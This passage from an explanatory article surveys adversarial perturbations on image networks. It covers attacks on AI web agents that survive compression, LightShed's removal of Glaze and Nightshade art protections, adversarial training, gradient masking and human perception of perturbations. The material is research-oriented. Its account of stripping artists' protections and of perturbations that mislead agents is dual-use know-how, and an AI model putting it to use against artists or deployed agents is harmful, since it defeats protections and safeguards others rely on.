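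| Clean-up by a trained network (DISCO) | 58.7% | – |
| Random noise of up to 16 steps | – | 45.7% |

Ordinary compression and blur didn't stop most of the attacks. The surviving perturbations probably contain fairly coarse patterns, since compression and blur mostly remove fine ones. Strong noise worked better against Han and colleagues' pictures, but it also reduced the agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks from 100% to 58.5%.

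Photographing a screen or a print combines several of these effects. The camera's pixels don't line up with the original's, so each one records a mix of light from several original pixels. The picture may also be slightly tilted and differently lit, and the camera usually compresses the result. A faint pattern fitted to one pixel grid should lose most of its effect, but a coarser pattern may not. Han and colleagues cite earlier work on perturbations designed to withstand geometric changes, so taking a new photograph isn't a dependable defence.

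### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists also use perturbations to protect their work. The programs Glaze and Nightshade make faint changes to a picture before an artist puts it online. These changes are meant to disrupt image generators later trained on the picture. People had downloaded the programs more than 8.8 million times, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025).

Glaze makes it harder for a model to extract the main features of an artist's style, according to the University of Cambridge (2025). For example, a model might represent a charcoal drawing much like an oil painting. A generator trained on many such drawings would learn the wrong style, although people would still see charcoal. Nightshade is more aggressive and makes the model associate the artist's style with unrelated concepts.

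This kind of protection works only if the perturbation is still there when training begins. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to detect and remove it. According to the University of Cambridge, the method detected pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection.

The method relies on the fact that these perturbations are more regular than the pictures they alter. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how it works. An autoencoder learns to ignore the subject of a picture and reproduce only the perturbation. LightShed then calculates the entropy of this output, a measure of how varied its values are. If the entropy is above a threshold, it treats the picture as protected and subtracts the estimated perturbation $\hat\delta$:

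$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta.$$

If the estimate is accurate, the picture's pixel values return almost to the originals, and its representation should too. LightShed also worked on Glaze and on combinations of protections, even after the pictures had been moderately processed further.

Resizing or compressing a picture weakens a perturbation even if nobody knows its pattern. LightShed instead learns the pattern from publicly available protected pictures. A less regular perturbation might be harder to learn, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* explores such designs. But artists can't add a better perturbation to copies that other people have already downloaded, and anyone who keeps those copies can wait for a better removal tool.

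## Can a model be made to depend on the relationships people see?

Glaze, Nightshade and attacks on web agents all work because networks respond to patterns that people don't notice. Compressing a picture or adding noise to it removes some of these patterns, but a network that ignores them would be a more thorough solution. The main way to produce one is adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures altered to mislead it.

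### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce its average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst version of each picture within a size limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

For each picture $x$ with label $y$, a program looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture, which keeps its original label. The program has to repeat the search each time it trains on the picture, because the weights have changed.

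In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used ten attack steps per picture on CIFAR-10 and let each pixel value change by at most eight brightness levels. The attack starts from a small random change. Each step then moves every pixel value two levels in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts any total change above eight back to eight. If a value starts 5 levels above its original and the gradient stays positive, the change grows to 7, then to 9, which the attack cuts back to 8.

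A linear classifier shows what this does to the weights. Suppose a pixel value is on average $\mu$ brightness steps above a midpoint in photographs of cats and $\mu$ below it in photographs of dogs. With a weight of size $|w|$ and the right sign, it adds $|w|\mu$ to the evidence for the correct class. An attacker who can change the value by $\varepsilon$ can take away $|w|\varepsilon$, which leaves

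$$|w|(\mu-\varepsilon).$$

In the earlier example, cats and dogs differed by a pattern half a brightness step deep. If an attacker can change each value by up to four steps, each value in the pattern would contribute $-3.5|w|$, so the best weight is zero. In a pattern 20 steps deep, each value would still contribute $16|w|$. Adversarial training therefore teaches the classifier to ignore faint patterns, even ones that would improve its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

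Adversarial training favours large differences, which people are more likely to see, but the formula doesn't favour comparisons between pixels over absolute values. If photographs taken by day are much brighter than those taken at night, a classifier that tells them apart using only average brightness could go through the training almost unchanged.

### What it costs

Adding ten attack steps to each training step makes training take nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. The factor would be eleven if an attack step took as much computation as an ordinary training step, but it probably takes less because it needs gradients for the pixels and not for the weights. Their best network trained on 300 million artificial pictures from an image generator. Training it took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, although the pictures were only 32 pixels wide.

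The other drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared the 30 robust ImageNet networks on the *RobustBench* leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate, ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 points better. The true gap may be larger, because he used accuracies from the original training recipe for many of the ordinary networks, and better recipes now exist.

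### How robust are the best networks?

In April 2026, the network with the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was by Bartoldson and colleagues. It classifies 73.71% of pictures correctly under perturbations of up to 8/255, and 93.68% of unaltered pictures. An ordinary network on the same list classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly, but none under attack. An adversarially trained network from 2018 classifies 44.04% correctly under attack.

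Bunzel reported in July 2026 that the leaderboard's highest robust accuracy on ImageNet was 62.12%, for perturbations of up to 4/255. The same network's accuracy on unperturbed images was 78.80%. The newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024, so better ones may exist.

Would larger networks and more pictures close the gap? Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality, then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With perfect artificial pictures, it is

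$$L=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. Making the network and the training set larger shrinks the first two terms but leaves $E$, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors.

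That is up to a billion times the computation behind their best network, so the figure is very uncertain. But they found a reason to expect a limit below 100%. Three members of their team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the network. If people classified all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the formula's limit.

The attack accounts for only part of the missing 9.5 points. The three people recognised only about 64% of the attacked pictures, but judging by their results, they also failed to recognise between 11% and 15% of the unaltered versions. Roughly 3 or 4 of those points would therefore be missing without any attack, because a photograph 32 pixels wide can be hard to recognise.

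Still, the attack often changed what people saw. The researchers judged that 727 of the 2,629 pictures no longer clearly showed the labeled object. Without them, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. Limiting changes to eight brightness steps therefore doesn't guarantee that the right answer stays the same, at least when the attacker has to fool a robust network.

### Do robust networks see more as people do?

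Engstrom and colleagues also altered one photograph to make its representation in an adversarially trained network match that of a second photograph. The altered photograph came to resemble the second, whereas with ordinary networks it had often still looked like the first. This also worked when they started from random noise, and with kinds of object that had not appeared in training.

They then limited how far the pixels could move. The ordinary network's representation reached the target after small changes to the pixels. The robust network's representation came close only after changes much larger than those in its training, so the training had also affected how it responded to changes well beyond that size.

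The robust network's individual activations were also easier to interpret. When Engstrom and colleagues adjusted a picture to make one activation as large as possible, recognisable patterns appeared that were similar whatever the starting picture. The same procedure on an ordinary network often produced meaningless patterns. These comparisons rely largely on people's judgement of the pictures, but the difference is easy to see.

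*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes a harder test. The researchers took four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, and made pictures on which a pair of them disagreed. For example, they might want network $f$ to see a lion and network $g$ a race car. A search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator to reduce

$$-\log f(\text{lion}\mid x)-\log g(\text{race car}\mid x),$$

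which is small only when both networks are confident in their different answers. Because the generator had learned from photographs, the results looked more like objects than pictures made by changing pixels directly. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 pictures, with ten judgements per picture.

The four networks agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because whichever label a person chose, one network of the pair agreed and the other didn't. The result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but it can't show how close they were as a group.

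Seventeen other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures provide a better measure. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These networks clearly share something with human judgement, and the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose pictures on which similar networks disagreed.

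The paper also cites an earlier experiment that compared robust networks with ordinary ones on handwritten digits and small photographs. When the two disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust network. Adversarial training therefore seems to bring networks' judgments closer to people's, but not all the way. The set of pictures that even the most robust networks classify as cats still has far more dimensions than the set of cat photographs, and adversarial training left scores on the visual anagrams about the same.

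### Why defences look stronger than they are

A defence can make attacks fail without making the network robust, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 before a network classifies the picture. A tiny change to a value usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. But slightly larger changes can still survive the rounding, as they do with JPEG compression, so the network may be as easy to fool as before.

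An attacker who knows about the rounding can pretend that it isn't there when computing the gradient, then test the resulting perturbation on the real system. This is an adaptive attack, one that takes the specific defence into account. RobustBench lists both the result of the standard AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced:

| CIFAR-10 defence | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
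|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, added to an earlier robust network | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's activations around their average. It seemed to raise the best network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points, from 73.71% to 75.28%. But under an attack that used an approximate gradient for the removal step, MeanSparse lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points. For the earlier network, an apparent gain of one point became a loss of about two.

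The leading ImageNet network also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% is an AutoAttack result. An adaptive attack might lower it too.

The perturbations that exposed the Stable Neural ODE were made with the adversarially trained network it was built on. They worked better than perturbations made with the Stable Neural ODE's own gradients, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. By contrast, several networks that relied on adversarial training alone lost at most 0.13 points when researchers added another attack to the standard ones. Adversarial training has held up better than most alternatives partly because it doesn't depend on hiding the gradient.

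Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed an alternative in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024). Their network receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with random noise added. Separate classifiers predict the class from several of its layers, and a voting rule combines their predictions so that no single classifier determines the answer.

The idea is reasonable because averaging blocks of pixels removes fine patterns, so a perturbation that works at every resolution needs some coarse structure, which people are more likely to see. A perturbation that changes the last layer's representation may also leave the earlier layers mostly unaffected, and predictions from those layers could outvote the last layer's. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 comparable to that of the best adversarially trained networks. Attacks on their network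 also produced changes that resembled the target class, as if the network used the same features as people.

Later in 2024, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested the defence again. They found that the random noise and the voting rule masked the gradients. Once they adapted their attacks to both, most of the robust accuracy disappeared. Combining resolutions may still help a little, but the original figures largely reflected how hard the network was to attack with standard tools. The recognisable changes didn't prove robustness either, because an attacker could choose others that people wouldn't recognise.

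*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives a more controlled example of a misleading sign. Durgule trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST in several ways and recorded each step of an attack on 3,000 pictures per version. Adversarially trained versions with substantially different robust accuracy looked similar in how smoothly the loss rose and how steady the gradient directions were, though some researchers treat these as informative about robustness. The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the versions better. Durgule didn't test any published defence, so the results show only that a smoothly rising loss and steady gradient directions don't indicate how robust a network is.

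Another possible approach is to change the kind of interactions a network learns. Networks trained to favour low-order interactions have resisted attacks better, but only on tables of data, not on pictures.

### When a network ignores too much

A network can ignore changes to a picture that matter. In the extreme case, a network that answered "dog" to every picture would never change its answer under attack. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define this failure as the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example: a person's answer changes while the network's output stays the same.

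To find such pictures, the researchers built a network that loses no information. It turns a picture with $d$ pixel values into $d$ output numbers, and it can run backwards, from the outputs to the picture. For ImageNet, the first 1,000 outputs are the class scores, $z_s$, and the classifier does not use the rest, $z_n$. The network was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, and its top answer was correct 70.5% of the time.

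Jacobsen and colleagues then took the class scores from one picture and the ignored numbers from another, and ran the network backwards:

$$x_{\text{new}}=F^{-1}\big(z_s^{\text{first}},\,z_n^{\text{second}}\big).$$

The new picture looked like the second one but had exactly the same class scores as the first. If the first showed a dog and the second a teapot, people would see a teapot in the new picture, but the network would give it the same probabilities as the dog. The numbers that the classifier ignored therefore contained nearly everything people use to recognise the object.

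Jacobsen and colleagues got similar results with an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting one photograph until its class scores nearly matched those of another. This second experiment is harder to interpret because the same picture can illustrate both failures. If the network classifies an adjusted photograph of a teapot as a dog, it is too sensitive, because a change that people ignore altered its answer. But it also isn't sensitive enough, because it gave nearly the same scores to a photograph of an actual dog, a completely different object. Jacobsen and colleagues make this point too, and regard the two failures as complementary.

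They blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for getting the class right but not for using all the evidence. If fur texture is enough to identify the dogs in the training set, also checking for a head and four legs barely lowers the loss. To fix this, they add a second classifier, trained to recognise the object from the ignored numbers, and train the main network to prevent this. The information about the object then has to go into the class scores. They prove that this works under certain assumptions, including that an attack doesn't add information about the class to the ignored numbers.

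Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. It trains the network to give the same answer after every change within the limit, even if the change turns the object into something else. In the CIFAR-10 test by Bartoldson and colleagues, a network could score 100% only by keeping the old label for hundreds of pictures in which people no longer clearly saw the object. A smaller limit would reduce this problem, but it would also let the network use more patterns that people can't see.

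A limit on how much pixel values can change accounts for the size of a change but not for whether it matters to people. People would ignore a large change in lighting, but a much smaller change in the right place can turn a 3 into an 8. Resistance to small perturbations therefore doesn't show that a network uses the relationships people use, and making the network resist larger ones doesn't necessarily bring it closer to using them.

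### Do adversarial perturbations affect people?

All these definitions assume that a faint perturbation doesn't affect people. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes experiments at Google DeepMind that tested this assumption. The researchers started with a photograph, such as one of a vase of flowers, and made two altered versions. A network classified one as a cat and the other as a truck. People saw both versions and had to answer "Which image is more cat-like?"

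Neither version looked anything like a cat, and participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Yet they chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more than half the time. This held for a wide variety of pictures, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two brightness steps. Both versions contained a perturbation, so people couldn't get this result by choosing the one that looked less natural.

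Elsayed and Mozer call the preference reliable, but they don't say how far above 50% it was. A reliable preference can be very small. With 10,000 independent answers, random variation would typically move the result by only half a percentage point, so even 51% would be some evidence of an effect. Elsayed and Mozer describe the influence as subtle and stress that people still saw the original object clearly, while the network no longer identified it.

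The question also makes the test much more sensitive than ordinary recognition. A slight trace of a cat can affect which of two nearly identical vases people choose, even when it is far too faint to make anyone say "cat". The experiment shows that some of the patterns that mislead networks also affect human vision, but not that people and networks give them similar weight.

Perturbations affect people more strongly when they are made with robust networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations made with ordinary networks fooled people only if they had little time to look, while those made with robust networks could fool them even with extra time. In their own test, the attack sometimes produced a clear picture of the wrong object. For 39% of the 727 pictures that no longer fitted their labels, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network.
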